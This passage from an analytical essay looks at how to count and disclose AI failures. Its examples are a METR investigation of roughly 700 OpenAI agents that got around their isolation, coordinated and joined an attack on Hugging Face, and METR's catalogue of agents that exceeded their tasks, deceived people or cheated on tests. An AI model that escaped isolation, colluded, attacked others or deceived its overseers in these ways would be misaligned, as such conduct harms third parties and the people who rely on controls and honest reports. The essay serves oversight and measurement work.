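Agents that communicate with one another are an extreme case. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack.

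An incident database would record one incident, while an analyst who counted agents would record 700 failures. If OpenAI had launched exactly 30,000 agents, 700 failures would be a rate of 2.3%, with a margin of error of less than 0.2 percentage points if the agents were independent. But they clearly weren't independent, so a repeat of the same test might have produced no attack, or one with thousands of agents.

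If we count by test, there is one attack in one test. The 95% confidence interval for the chance of an attack in a similar test is then 2.5% to 100%, so we learn almost nothing about that chance from the data. Even this interval assumes that analysts picked the test at random, but they are studying it because of the attack.

The right count depends on the question. Someone estimating how often large tests lead to attacks should count this as one case. The individual agents are informative about how likely an agent is to join an attack that others have begun. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90% quickly joined in. That is strong evidence that agents were very likely to join in this context, but it doesn't show how likely an agent would be to start an attack on its own.

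It also does not give a rate for one model, since OpenAI's test included several. The agents' decisions were also linked. In nine of 30 runs that METR sampled at random, the agent had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. If that agent had behaved differently, hundreds of others might have too. METR's investigation did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

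### What outsiders can check

Outside investigators can learn a lot about a single incident if a company cooperates. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. The first dataset was incomplete, and the team substantially revised its findings when OpenAI provided more. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says the report notes any important removals. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should also trace misbehaviour to the training that caused it, which could take weeks or months. Such work can explain why a model failed, but it doesn't measure how often the model fails.

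METR also keeps a public catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of cases in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It contained 44 cases in June 2026, of which 18 came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR scores each case on how far the agent exceeded its task and how much it tried to deceive people. The agent did both in 25 cases, but it never effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence.

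METR's catalogue has no denominator, and its counts depend on how METR found the cases. Twenty-one come from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post, mainly because Anthropic's documents described more individual cases in enough detail to include. In its own tests, METR found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating, but it included only the most interesting. METR also can't rule out that companies missed or did not disclose much worse incidents.

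Laws could force companies to disclose more, but the current rules focus on individual serious events. Mengesha and colleagues reviewed them in May 2026, and these are the main reporting duties they describe:

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities |
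| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A few frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | The state |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A few frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | The state |

None of these laws requires companies to publish their incident reports, and the EU has no duty to combine the reports that reach its different authorities. Anyone can read METR's catalogue, so it is more useful to an outside analyst in that respect. The legal reports should eventually be more complete for the most serious events, but they would still be counts without usage figures.

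The EU comes closest to requiring the data needed to calculate a failure rate. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform after release, and a code of practice has a similar measure for the most capable general-purpose models. But neither specifies a method, so two companies could comply and still produce incomparable rates.

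In October 2026, Matias and Zhang argued that New York's law defines frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them, even though the risk from an agent depends more on its autonomy, its tools and where people use it. They also argued that the law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and that no standards exist for what counts as an AI incident.

### The smallest useful disclosure

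Outsiders could estimate a standardised rate without seeing a single conversation. They would not need to know how many people use the model either, because a standardised rate replaces the model's own context mix with a fixed one. For each model, a company would have to publish:

- the number of conversations it graded in each context, and the number flagged, using the same definitions of contexts and failures as other companies
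- how it chose those conversations, and which traffic it left out
- the grader's sensitivity and false-positive rate for that model in each context, with the number of human-checked conversations behind them
- the number of separate users behind the graded conversations and behind the flags, or the number of separate tests if agents could communicate

An invented example shows how outsiders could use this. Two companies publish results for random samples of conversations, and analysts correct them for grader error:

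| | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations graded | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Failures among them | 100 | 20 |
| Conversations with people in crisis | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Failures among them | 200 | 200 |
| Crude rate per 100,000 | 30 | 100 |
| Standardised rate per 100,000, with 0.5% in crisis | 20 | 15 |

E's crude rate is more than three times D's because so many of E's users are in crisis. But E fails half as often as D with those users and equally often with everyone else, so its standardised rate is lower.

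Differences between users within each context would remain. Finer categories would help reduce these, as would running both models on the same conversations. Companies could also choose favourable samples or lenient graders, so an independent auditor would have to select some of the conversations and regrade them. The auditor would need access to private chats, but only the resulting numbers would need to be made public.
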